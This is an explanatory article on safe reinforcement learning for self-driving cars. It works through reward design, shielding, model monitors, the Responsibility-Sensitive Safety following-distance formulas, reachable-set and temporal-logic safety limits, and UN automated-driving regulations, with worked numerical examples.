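# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: verified limits on a learning driver, and what happens when the road departs from the model

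## A driver that learns, and what it means to verify it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. A program learning to drive tries out accelerations and lane changes, usually in a simulator. It receives a reward for progress and a penalty for crashes, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. It can become a quick and fluent driver, but nothing in the training guarantees that it will never pull out in front of a cyclist. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning work on that problem.

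One approach places a verified controller between the learning program and the vehicle. At each moment the controller works out which actions are safe, and the learner chooses only among those. "Verified" here means only that somebody has proved that the controller keeps a stated safety limit in a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The proof's value on a real road depends on how closely the model matches conditions there.

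### A left turn as a decision problem

Suppose a car has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. Another car is coming along the cross street, and a pedestrian may use any of three crosswalks. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, trained a driver on this task in simulation. The car follows a set path through the junction, so the driver chooses only the acceleration: −4 m/s² (hard braking), −2 m/s² (moderate braking), 0 (steady speed) or +2 m/s².

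Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The *state* is the information a decision may depend on, here the position, speed, lane and intended route of the two cars and the pedestrian. The *actions* are the four accelerations. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state. The simulated pedestrian walks at 1 m/s plus a random −1, 0 or +1 m/s, so after the same braking from the same state, the pedestrian may move at 0, 1 or 2 m/s, each with probability one third. The *reward* is a number the driver receives at every step. Bouton and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for completing the turn, a penalty for a collision and, in some runs, a small penalty for each action to discourage delay.

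The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the traffic got there. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, doubt that other road users behave that way. A motorist who has let three gaps go by may well force their way into the fourth, but a state that lists only positions and speeds doesn't include the motorist's impatience.

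A *policy* is the rule by which the driver picks an action in each state. Learning means searching for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bouton and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates for each state $s$ and action $a$ the return $Q(s,a)$ to expect from taking $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The correct values satisfy

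$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],$$

with $s'$ the next state. The learner keeps nudging its estimates towards the right-hand side, and the finished driver takes the action with the highest $Q$.

The learner has to try an action to find out what it leads to, even if the action looks poor so far, which is called *exploration*. A common method is to take a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the best-looking one otherwise. If the random action is to accelerate at 2 m/s² towards an occupied crosswalk, the result is a penalty and a restart in a simulator, but on a real street it could kill someone. A guarantee for a car that keeps learning on the road therefore has to cover the training as well as the finished policy.

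### Why a penalty for crashes is no guarantee

Penalizing crashes heavily may not prevent them, because $J$ is an average and gains elsewhere can offset the penalty.

Suppose the learner can choose between two policies for the left turn, with invented figures. The bold policy takes 20 steps and crashes in 1% of turns, while the cautious one takes 40 steps and crashes in 0.1%. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, a completed turn adds 1, and a crash subtracts $c$. Without discounting, the bold policy averages $0.99-0.01c-0.20$ and the cautious one $0.999-0.001c-0.40$. The bold policy scores higher for every $c$ below about 21. Above that, the learner switches to the cautious policy, which still crashes once in a thousand turns. Changing $c$ changes how the learner trades speed against crashes, but no value of $c$ is itself a limit on the crash rate.

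Bouton and colleagues varied the collision penalty between 1 and 5 and the penalty per action between 0 and 0.05. At a collision penalty of 5, the car stayed where it was. The reward-trained driver they report for the full task, with both another car and a pedestrian, crashed in 0.96% of 10,000 simulated turns.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) work out how much risk a given penalty allows by finding the crash probability $q$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. With a reward of 1 for arriving, −5 for crashing and 0 for staying put, the two are equal when $(1-q)-5q=0$, so $q=1/6$. Under the penalty that froze the left-turning car, driving is therefore better than staying parked even for a driver who crashes on almost one trip in six. The car probably froze because a beginner crashes more often than that, so standing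 still has the higher expected return, and a car that stands still doesn't learn to drive better. Knox and colleagues also describe this trap.

They also applied the calculation to nine reward functions from published work on learned driving. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. None demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

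Making the penalty very large does not help much either. An accident with probability $p$ and penalty $r$ contributes $-pr$ to the average return, while ordinary trips in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' set-up score between −1 and 1. To reduce the accident probability to $10^{-9}$, $r$ has to be far above $1/p$, which is a billion. The variance of the return then grows roughly as $pr^2$, which is larger than $r$. The learner has to estimate an average from samples that nearly always lie between −1 and 1 but once in a billion trips equal minus several billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard constraints should be enforced outside the learner. In their design, the learner outputs "desires", such as a target speed or which car to let through, and a planner that does not learn turns them into a trajectory that satisfies the constraints.

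Other methods keep safety out of the reward and limit the expected amount of unsafe behavior during training. This limit still applies to an average, and Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that it leaves unsafe states too probable. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) get better results with a newer training method in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*. They compute separate learning signals for efficiency and safety, reduce the conflict between them, and report "near-zero" violations in simulated multi-lane traffic. That measured rate is good, but it doesn't guarantee safety in scenes that weren't simulated.

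### What a proof adds, and on what conditions

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, describe the alternative for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. The developer writes a model, such as differential equations for a car's motion, and a computer-checked proof that the control software keeps the car out of unsafe states. The proof covers everything the model allows, however unlikely. Fulton and Platzer consider it unsafe to leave out a disturbance with a probability of 5%, since it may still happen on a long drive. At 5% per decision, the probability that it happens at least once in twenty decisions is $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$. Testing gives weaker assurance, even about the simulator. Ten thousand simulated turns without a crash are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of 3 in 10,000.

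The proof comes with conditions. Guarantees of this kind share one form:

If the model is right, the car perceives the state correctly, it starts from a safe state, and a permitted action always exists, then the car never breaks the safety limit, or breaks it with at most a stated probability.

A small case makes the conditions concrete. A pedestrian is on a crosswalk 10 m ahead, the car is doing 8 m/s, and the limit is to stop before the crosswalk. With brakes that deliver 4 m/s², stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/8$ metres, here 8 m. The safe set therefore contains every state whose remaining distance is at least $v^2/8$. Hard braking never takes the car out of this set, because the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. All four conditions hold, and the car stops in time. Each of them can fail:

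- The road is slippery and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², so the model is wrong. The car reaches the crosswalk at 4.9 m/s.
- The sensors place the crosswalk at 10 m when it is 7 m away. Even immediate full braking carries the car onto it at 2.8 m/s. Distance is not the only thing to get wrong: Bouton and colleagues assume that the car knows which way the other driver means to turn.
- The controller takes over only 6 m before the crosswalk. The car arrives at 4 m/s at best.
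- A further rule forbids stopping in the oncoming lane. If a pedestrian steps onto the far crosswalk in mid-turn, possibly none of the four accelerations satisfies both rules.

*Realizability* means that a safe action exists in every state. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a way to verify this in advance.

The guarantee can be strict or probabilistic. A strict guarantee must hold whatever the surroundings do, within the limits of the model. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that this can be unrealistic, since a controller that must assume its sensors will always fail can do nothing useful. A probabilistic guarantee instead keeps the risk within a stated bound. This is harder than it looks because small risks accumulate, and a hundred decisions that each add a 0.1% risk of collision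 add up to nearly 10%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that standard probabilistic controllers of this type do not guarantee the bound over a whole run. They also prove that no such controller can both guarantee the bound and avoid interfering with every safe policy.

### Learner, shield, monitor and fallback

The current approach goes back to two papers presented at the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, first circulated in 2017. It brought the *shield*, a component that removes or replaces every action outside the permitted set, into reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* started from equations of motion and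 added a *model monitor*, which checks during driving that the last observed movement fits the model used in the proof. The other two parts of the system are the learner and a *fallback manoeuvre* for when none of the learner's proposed actions is permitted.

Suppose the car near the crosswalk decides every half second. One round goes as follows.

1. The sensors deliver the state: 10 m to go, 8 m/s.
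2. The model monitor compares it with the previous state and action. If the car was doing 10 m/s and braked at −4 m/s², the model predicts 8 m/s now, and the movement fits. A reading of 9 m/s would be a departure from the model.
3. The shield works out the permitted actions, meaning those after which the car can still stop in time.
4. The learner picks one of them, and the car carries it out for half a second.
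5. The learner receives the reward and the new state, and updates its estimates.

For the third step the arithmetic is short:

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 0.5 s (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 9 | 5.75 | 10.1 | no |
| 0 | 8 | 6.00 | 8.0 | no |
| −2 | 7 | 6.25 | 6.1 | yes |
| −4 | 6 | 6.50 | 4.5 | yes |

The learner can choose −2 m/s², which loses less time. The proof does not have to cover how the learner chooses, so a neural network of any size can make the choice.

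Designs differ in how they handle failures. If the model monitor finds a mismatch, Fulton and Platzer's 2018 algorithm lets the learner take any action, because the permitted set came from a model that has just failed. If the model still fits but the permitted set is empty, a common fallback is to take the least risky action available. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) build that rule into their software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, and Bouton and colleagues use a similar one for the left turn.

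### Before the choice or after it

In the round just described, the shield acts before the learner and limits its choice to the permitted accelerations, −2 and −4 m/s². Alshiekh and colleagues call this *preemptive* shielding. In their *post-posed* version, the learner first chooses an action, such as +2 m/s², and the shield either allows it or replaces it with a permitted one. Later papers use the terms pre-shield and post-shield for these two versions.

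A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, which several popular ones now do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. Its drawback is that, during training, it is unclear which action earned the reward when the learner proposed +2 but the car braked. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the action the car carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of treating the rejected proposal. Punishing it teaches the learner to avoid it but does not ensure that it disappears from the final policy. If it instead receives the reward of its replacement, the learner may keep proposing it indefinitely. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

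Shielding can also speed up learning. Alshiekh and colleagues had a simulated car learn to circle a block, with a shield whose only information was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never hit a wall and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the run. The modelling was easy because walls do not move. In a 2026 grid-world test by Pranger and Könighofer, a learner without a shield received a penalty of 1 each time it slipped into lava. It reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping in throughout training. Their shielded learners, which had to tolerate some chance of slipping, had few such accidents.

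Even so, shields remain rare in everyday reinforcement learning. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to missing software and the work of writing the model. Their library connects shield computation to standard training tools and automatically generates models for its own grid worlds. For any other environment, including a road, someone still has to write the model by hand.

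## The safety limits: distance, occupied space, traffic rules and accepted risk

Besides a model of the road, the developer has to write a safety limit precise enough for a computer to check at every step. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles*, warns that even plain collision avoidance needs careful wording, because under a loosely worded limit, standing still at an urban junction may be the only provably safe action. Researchers have based these limits on the gap to the car ahead, the space that other road users might occupy, traffic rules, and the probability of a crash. The limits depend on different assumptions, so they fail in different circumstances.

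### The gap to the car ahead

Take a follower at speed $v_f$ behind a leader at speed $v_l$. The leader brakes to a stop with deceleration $a$. The follower notices after a reaction time $t$ and then brakes equally hard. Stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/(2a)$ metres, so the leader covers $v_l^2/(2a)$. The follower covers $v_f t$ before braking and $v_f^2/(2a)$ while braking. To stop short of the leader, the follower needs a gap at least as large as the difference:

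$$d=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a}+v_f t.$$

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff use this formula for a learner that changes lanes in recorded German highway traffic. They set $a=11.5$ m/s² and $t=0.32$ s. For a follower at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a leader at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the first term is $275/23\approx 12.0$ m and the second is 9.6 m, so the safe distance is about 21.6 m.

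On a wet road where both cars can brake only half as hard, at 5.75 m/s², the first term doubles and the safe distance grows to about 33.5 m. A follower that still keeps 21.6 m hits the leader 3.2 seconds after the leader starts to brake, at a closing speed of 6.8 m/s. The derivation is correct, but the 21.6 m assumes more grip than the tyres have on this road.

Using the same value of $a$ for both cars can also make the required gap too short. At equal speeds the braking terms cancel, so a follower at 30 m/s may drive 9.6 m behind the leader. If the follower can brake at only 8 m/s² while the leader brakes at 11.5 m/s², it needs a gap of 26.7 m. Krasowski and colleagues took 11.5 m/s², about 1.2 g, from common values for midsize cars such as the BMW 320i. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that most vehicles are not designed to brake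 at more than 1 g.

In the lane-changing system, the formula only sets a penalty in the reward, which is 10 points at half the safe distance, compared with 100 for a crash. The system's hard limit applies to occupied space.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, cannot stop one of them from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, whose earlier work separated a learner's "desires" from hard constraints, start from this case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), written at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems then owned by Intel. They argue that a car required never to be in a crash could not leave the parking lot. Instead, they try to express mathematically the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to be careful but lets them make reasonable assumptions about everyone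 else.

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model has five informal rules. A car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others have not given it. It must be careful where it cannot see far, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

For the first rule they derive a minimum gap. Written with the symbols used above, it is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_f\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_f+a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_f}-\frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}\right).$$

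Here $\rho$ is the follower's response time and $a_{\text{acc}}$ is its maximum allowed acceleration during that time. The follower can be relied on to brake at $b_f$ and has to expect the leader to brake as hard as $b_l$. Unlike the simpler formula, this one covers a follower that is speeding up when the leader brakes, and it uses a separate braking rate for each car.

The 2017 paper leaves the values to regulators. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites an example set: $\rho=0.3$ s, $a_{\text{acc}}=2$, $b_f=4$ and $b_l=8$ m/s². For the same two cars at 30 and 25 m/s, the gap becomes $9+0.09+117.05-39.06\approx 87$ m, four times the 21.6 m from the first formula. Most of the difference comes from $b_f$, which Hasuo describes as comfortable braking, not an emergency stop. This leaves some braking capacity in reserve. On the wet road in the example, where the tyres still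 allow 5.75 m/s², the follower can brake at 4 m/s² and 87 m is enough, but on ice it would not be.

RSS also prescribes a *proper response* when the gap gets too small. For at most $\rho$ seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than $a_{\text{acc}}$. After that, it must brake at $b_f$ or harder until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped. The safety proof is by induction over these episodes. Just before an episode begins, the gap is still at least $d_{\min}$, which is defined so that the proper response from there avoids a collision. The episode ends when the gap recovers or the follower stops, and a stopped follower may not move off until the gap is safe, so the next episode also starts from a safe gap. When several cars are nearby, the vehicle calculates a separate limit on its own acceleration for each and obeys the lowest.

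If the leader brakes harder than $b_l$, the induction no longer holds. Raising $b_l$ makes that rarer but lengthens the gap. If $b_l$ were infinite, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and with the other example values it would keep a gap of 126 m at 30 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such a setting would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

In a project that Intel funded, Koopman and colleagues found that the formula misses a case. Its derivation compares where the two cars come to rest, which is enough only if the follower's brakes are weaker than the leader's. Suppose both cars are driving at 25 m/s, and the leader brakes at 0.3 g. The follower takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 0.3 g, and then brakes at 1 g. The follower would stop in so much less distance that the formula returns a minimum gap of zero,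 which permits driving bumper to bumper. But the follower closes in on the leader before it starts braking, so the cars would collide long before either stopped. Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula requires a gap of 1.4 m.

The same study calculates how much the required following gap depends on the road. With both cars travelling at 25 m/s, the gap ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m depending on each car's braking. The longest gap is for a follower on ice behind a leader with excellent grip, while a typical gap on a good dry surface is about 40 m. Braking also varies along a single road, because gravity works against the brakes downhill and tyres use part of their grip for turning in a bend. A single worst-case gap would keep cars more than half a kilometre apart even on a warm summer day, so Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into small regions, such as flat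 dry pavement or a hill with ice patches, and proving a gap for each. They do not claim that this removes the uncertainty, since the car could still pick the wrong region.

### Is it enough not to cause the crash?

RSS drew criticism as soon as Mobileye published it. EE Times reported that observers asked how an industry could define safety for itself, and whether "safety" and "assigning faults" are the same thing. A car could satisfy a limit on blame and still be in many crashes if others were at fault.

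Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied that this misreads the model. Under RSS, an automated car with a green light is still at fault if it hits a driver who has run a red light and is blocking the junction. The car may even break a traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line, to avoid a collision that someone else is causing, provided this doesn't cause another collision. Shashua also reported reviewing an American government typology of 6 million crashes, in which 37 scenarios covered 99.4% of the crashes, and finding no case where RSS and common sense would blame different drivers.

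The first half of the reply answers the charge that RSS ignores other people's mistakes, since the fifth rule requires the car to avoid a crash when it can. The crash typology addresses only whether the model assigns blame as people would, and doesn't estimate how often an RSS car would be hit. The mathematical guarantee of zero crashes holds only if every road user keeps to the assumptions, which Hasuo considers unrealistic to expect of human drivers.

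Blame is harder to assign once reaction times are included. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds these delays to the definitions and finds that the dangerous situation may then have different start times for two cars in the same crash. The start time matters because responsibility depends on what each car did afterwards. The paper still proves that a car following the policy will not be held responsible.

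Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that test miles cannot establish safety, because showing a rate of one fatal error in a billion hours would take 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the software would restart the count. The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) called this a straw man, because nobody had demanded a billion hours of driving before allowing such cars on the market. The two can both be right, since fewer miles would be enough to support a more modest claim. Test miles also give evidence about the crash rate in real traffic, which the RSS theorem does not supply.

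### Space that others might occupy

A following distance covers one leader in one lane. It is no help with a pedestrian at the kerb or a car that might change lanes from the side. For these, a limit on occupied space is more suitable. Let $E(\tau)$ be the area that the automated car covers at time $\tau$ if it carries out the proposed manoeuvre, and let $O_i(\tau)$ be the reachable set of road user $i$, meaning all the positions this road user could occupy by then under the stated assumptions. The manoeuvre satisfies the limit if

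$$E(\tau)\cap O_i(\tau)=\varnothing\quad\text{for every road user } i\text{ and every }\tau\in[0,h],$$

where $h$ is the planning horizon. Krasowski and colleagues plan up to 2.7 seconds ahead and leave the sets $O_i$ to a program called SPOT, which computes them from physical limits and traffic rules.

If a pedestrian stands 4 m from the car's path and the model allows walking speeds of up to 2 m/s, the reachable set touches the path after 2 seconds. A car 4.5 m long, driving at 10 m/s with 10 m to go, has passed completely after 1.45 seconds, so it may drive on. With 20 m to go, the car would arrive just as the reachable set does, so it has to slow down even if the pedestrian never moves. Braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough to stop in time.

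This limit needs only a bound on what the pedestrian can do, not a forecast of what the pedestrian will probably do. The bound combines physical limits with assumptions about behavior, such as SPOT's assumption that no vehicle drives backwards on a motorway. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) observes that reachable sets of this type leave out behavior for which the other road user alone would be responsible. In that respect, the limit on occupied space uses the same kind of premise as RSS, and neither covers a driver who turns onto the motorway in the wrong direction.

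### Collision-free and already doomed

A car can satisfy the condition $E\cap O_i=\varnothing$ now and for the next second and still be unable to avoid a collision. For example, a car at 30 m/s with brakes that deliver 6 m/s² needs $900/12=75$ m to stop. If a stationary queue is 60 m ahead and barriers on both sides prevent the car from swerving around it, the car will hit the queue at 13.4 m/s even if it brakes fully at once. But it would satisfy the condition for the next second even without braking, because it would still be 30 m from the queue.

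Robotics researchers call such a situation an *inevitable collision state*, meaning that the vehicle will collide whatever it does. A car can enter such a state if the safety check covers only whether its present state is free of collisions. Checking over a longer horizon helps, but the car may still be in an inevitable collision state when the horizon ends, however long it is.

A safe set solves this problem. A safe set $S$ contains only collision-free states, and from each of them at least one action keeps the car in $S$, whatever the other road users do within the model. A car that starts in $S$ and always chooses such an action never leaves, so the guarantee has no time limit. In this example, as in the earlier crosswalk example, $S$ consists of the states with enough room left to stop. At 30 m/s and 60 m the car is already outside $S$. It made its mistake at 75 m, when it could still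 have braked in time.

Ideally, the safety limits would permit every state from which a collision can still be avoided, because any smaller safe set forbids some harmless driving. Krasowski and colleagues note that computing inevitable collision states becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows, so they use a stricter test. A manoeuvre passes only if it avoids all reachable sets during the planning horizon and ends in a state known to be safe from then on. They check the end state by adding a full-braking trajectory, which the car never drives, to show that a way out exists at the end of the plan.

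### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Some traffic rules govern the order of events rather than positions. A driver has to stop before crossing a line, or keep yielding until the crosswalk is clear. Researchers write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". $\mathsf G\,p$ means that $p$ is true at every step from now on, $\mathsf F\,p$ that it is true at one or more of those steps, $\mathsf X\,p$ that it is true at the next step, and $p\;\mathsf U\;q$ that $q$ eventually becomes true and $p$ stays true until then.

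UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, offers a rule to translate. In the text that the legal database Lexploria reproduces, a vehicle may temporarily be closer to the car in front than the minimum distance, for instance because someone has cut in. It must then restore the distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. Let "close" mean that the gap is below the minimum. The rule then becomes

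$$\mathsf G\big(\text{close}\rightarrow((\neg\text{harsh}\vee\text{emergency})\;\mathsf U\;\neg\text{close})\big).$$

Whenever the gap is too small, the car does not brake harshly, except in an emergency, until the gap is large enough again.

Translating the rule into a formula requires decisions that the legal wording leaves open. Someone has to put a number on "harsh" and define an emergency in terms of things the car can measure. "The next opportunity" is harder to define, because the operator $\mathsf U$ only requires the gap to recover at some point. A car that stays too close for an hour has not yet broken the formula, so a shield would have no particular moment at which to step in. A shield could enforce the rule with a deadline of, say, five seconds, but the developer rather than the regulator would then be choosing that deadline.

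Neither a limit of this kind nor a limit on collisions implies the other, since a car can obey every traffic rule and still crash, or cross a solid line without harming anyone. The two can also conflict, as in Shashua's example of crossing the line to avoid a collision. Writing "never cross a solid line" with a plain $\mathsf G$ forbids that escape, so the formula needs an exception that defines when an escape is necessary. Krasowski's thesis applies temporal logic to complete traffic rules, but those rules are for ships on the open sea.

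### Accepting a stated risk

Strict safety limits can prevent a car from driving at all. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a street lined with parked cars, where a child might run out from behind any of them. If the car must assume that every parked car hides a child who will run out at the worst moment, traffic never moves.

Bouton and colleagues instead state the limit as a formula together with a probability. For the left turn they write

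$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s\models \mathsf G\,\neg\text{collision})>0.99,$$

which means that a car starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ has a probability above 0.99 of never colliding. How a shield keeps a learner within such a bound is a separate problem. As a definition, though, the formula already raises a question of scope. "Never" covers the whole run of the model, and here the run is one left turn, so the risk still adds up from one turn to the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a very different figure in mind when they discuss a target of $10^{-9}$ fatal errors per hour of driving. A stated probability means little without the event that it counts and the period or number of trips that it covers.

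A limit on occupied space requires only that the pedestrian walks no faster than 2 m/s, while the probabilistic limit also requires the model to be right about how often pedestrians walk at each speed. If real pedestrians walk at 2 m/s half the time, rather than a third of the time as in Bouton and colleagues' simulation, the strict guarantee still holds because 2 m/s is within the bound, but the 0.99 figure is no longer proven.

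### Law and standards in late 2026

Regulation No. 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It applies to roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic, and its original version capped the speed at 60 km/h, according to the copy of the text at MarkLines. Its minimum following distance is the car's own speed multiplied by a time gap, which the regulation sets by speed in a table. The formula does not include the speed of the car ahead or either car's braking. Korea's expert explained, in working group records at GlobalAutoRegs, that the time gaps followed traffic rules, while the reference decelerations came from a separate UN regulation on brakes.

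A calculation for a following vehicle travelling at 30 m/s shows how much this matters. The last row uses the two-second rule of thumb instead of the regulation's table.

| Rule | Gap behind a leader at 25 m/s | Gap behind a leader at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Equal braking at 11.5 m/s², reaction 0.32 s | 21.6 m | 47.6 m |
| Equal braking at 5.75 m/s² (wet road) | 33.5 m | 85.7 m |
| RSS with Hasuo's example values | 87.1 m | 124.6 m |
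| Time gap of 2 s | 60.0 m | 60.0 m |

Behind a leader at nearly the same speed, a two-second gap is ample by the first formula but too short by RSS. Behind a slow leader on a wet road, a car that keeps the two-second gap at 60 m is already too close to brake safely. A fixed time gap is easy to inspect and to explain to a driver, but on its own it does not prove that the car can stop. Regulation No. 157 therefore also describes traffic situations that the system must handle. Alms and colleagues, who study the regulation with the traffic simulator SUMO, list three: another vehicle cutting in, a vehicle ahead leaving the lane and revealing a slower one, and a leader braking.

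In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted newer rules that cover automated driving as a whole. GlobalAutoRegs lists two versions under two treaties, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The central requirement in the January draft was that a system be free of unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft sets no single performance figure. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also have audited safety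 management and keep monitoring how their vehicles perform after release.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of the parties disagree. China has its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to July 2026 and which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

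A developer with a verified controller can use the proof as part of a safety case. But before a shield can use a comparison with a careful human, someone must turn it into gaps, sets or probabilities and then justify the numbers. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, addresses part of that work by covering what a safety model should assume about the reasonably foreseeable behavior of other road users. Hasuo considers the effort behind it especially notable among attempts to bring RSS into standards.

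### Harm that the limits do not count

Most of these limits barely account for the vehicle behind. Suppose an automated car at 25 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² to stay clear of a pedestrian's reachable set, with a truck 15 m behind it at the same speed. The truck driver reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s². The truck hits the car 2.1 seconds after the car starts braking, at a closing speed of about 11 m/s. Under RSS, the truck driver was following too closely and is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately left out any duty towards the car behind. If a car had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from the rear, that duty could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front, and it would no longer be possible to simply treat each neighbor separately. Krasowski and colleagues' distance penalty likewise accounts for the following vehicle only during a lane change.

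Safety limits can also easily miss crashes that the automated car causes between other vehicles. Shashua describes an aggressive merge that makes the car behind brake and swerve into a third vehicle. This merge would not violate a limit that only compares the automated car's path with the reachable sets, because nothing hit the automated car. RSS has a rule against reckless cutting in for such cases.

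The formula $\mathsf G\,\neg\text{collision}$ does not distinguish between a scraped mirror and a pedestrian's death. A designer could set separate limits for them, with a much lower accepted probability for the death. RSS does not rank crashes by severity, so the car may not avoid one crash by causing another that looks milder. Shashua argues that a judgement of severity can miss something decisive, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car.

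## Proving a set of driving actions safe from the equations of motion

A safety limit such as "never touch the car ahead" helps a learning driver only once someone has worked out which actions satisfy it. In their 2018 method, Justified Speculative Control, Fulton and Platzer derive those actions from a proof about the car's equations of motion. "Speculative" refers to the learner's freedom to choose its actions after the model monitor detects a mismatch between the model and the observed motion, a case the safety guarantee does not cover.

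### A logic for cars and their controllers

A controller picks a new acceleration a few times per second, while the car's speed and position change continuously in between. A proof has to cover both, because two cars can collide between two decisions. Fulton and Platzer use *differential dynamic logic*, in which a short program can contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions:

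| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x:=e$ | Set $x$ to the value $e$ |
| $?Q$ | Continue only if $Q$ is true |
| $\alpha\cup\beta$ | Do either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha;\beta$ | Do $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\{x'=f(x)\;\&\;Q\}$ | Let $x$ change according to the equation for any length of time, as long as $Q$ stays true |
| $\alpha^*$ | Repeat $\alpha$ any number of times |

The sign $\cup$ leaves the choice open, so one program can describe every driver who keeps to certain rules. The formula $[\alpha]\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every possible run of $\alpha$. A safety claim then has the form

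$$\text{init}\rightarrow[(\text{ctrl};\text{plant})^*]\,\text{safe},$$

where "ctrl" is the control program and "plant" the motion. If the initial condition is true, every run of control followed by motion, repeated any number of times, ends in a safe state. A run may end at any moment of the motion, so the claim includes all the moments between decisions. The number of repetitions has no upper bound, so it also holds for trips of any length.

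KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the logic's rules. It can't find every proof by itself. Fulton and Platzer explain in their review that the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can settle all formulas of this form. Developers therefore combine automatic search with their own ideas.

### Cruise control in relative coordinates

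Fulton and Platzer's example is adaptive cruise control, with a follower and a leader in one lane. The model doesn't track two separate positions. It uses the gap $r$ between the cars and their relative speed $v$, which is negative while the gap is closing. The follower has three actions. A relative acceleration of $+A$ opens the gap, so it corresponds to braking. With $-B$ the follower speeds up towards the leader, and with 0 the relative speed stays the same. Each decision stands for at most $T$ seconds. For positive $A$, $B$ and $T$, the claim is

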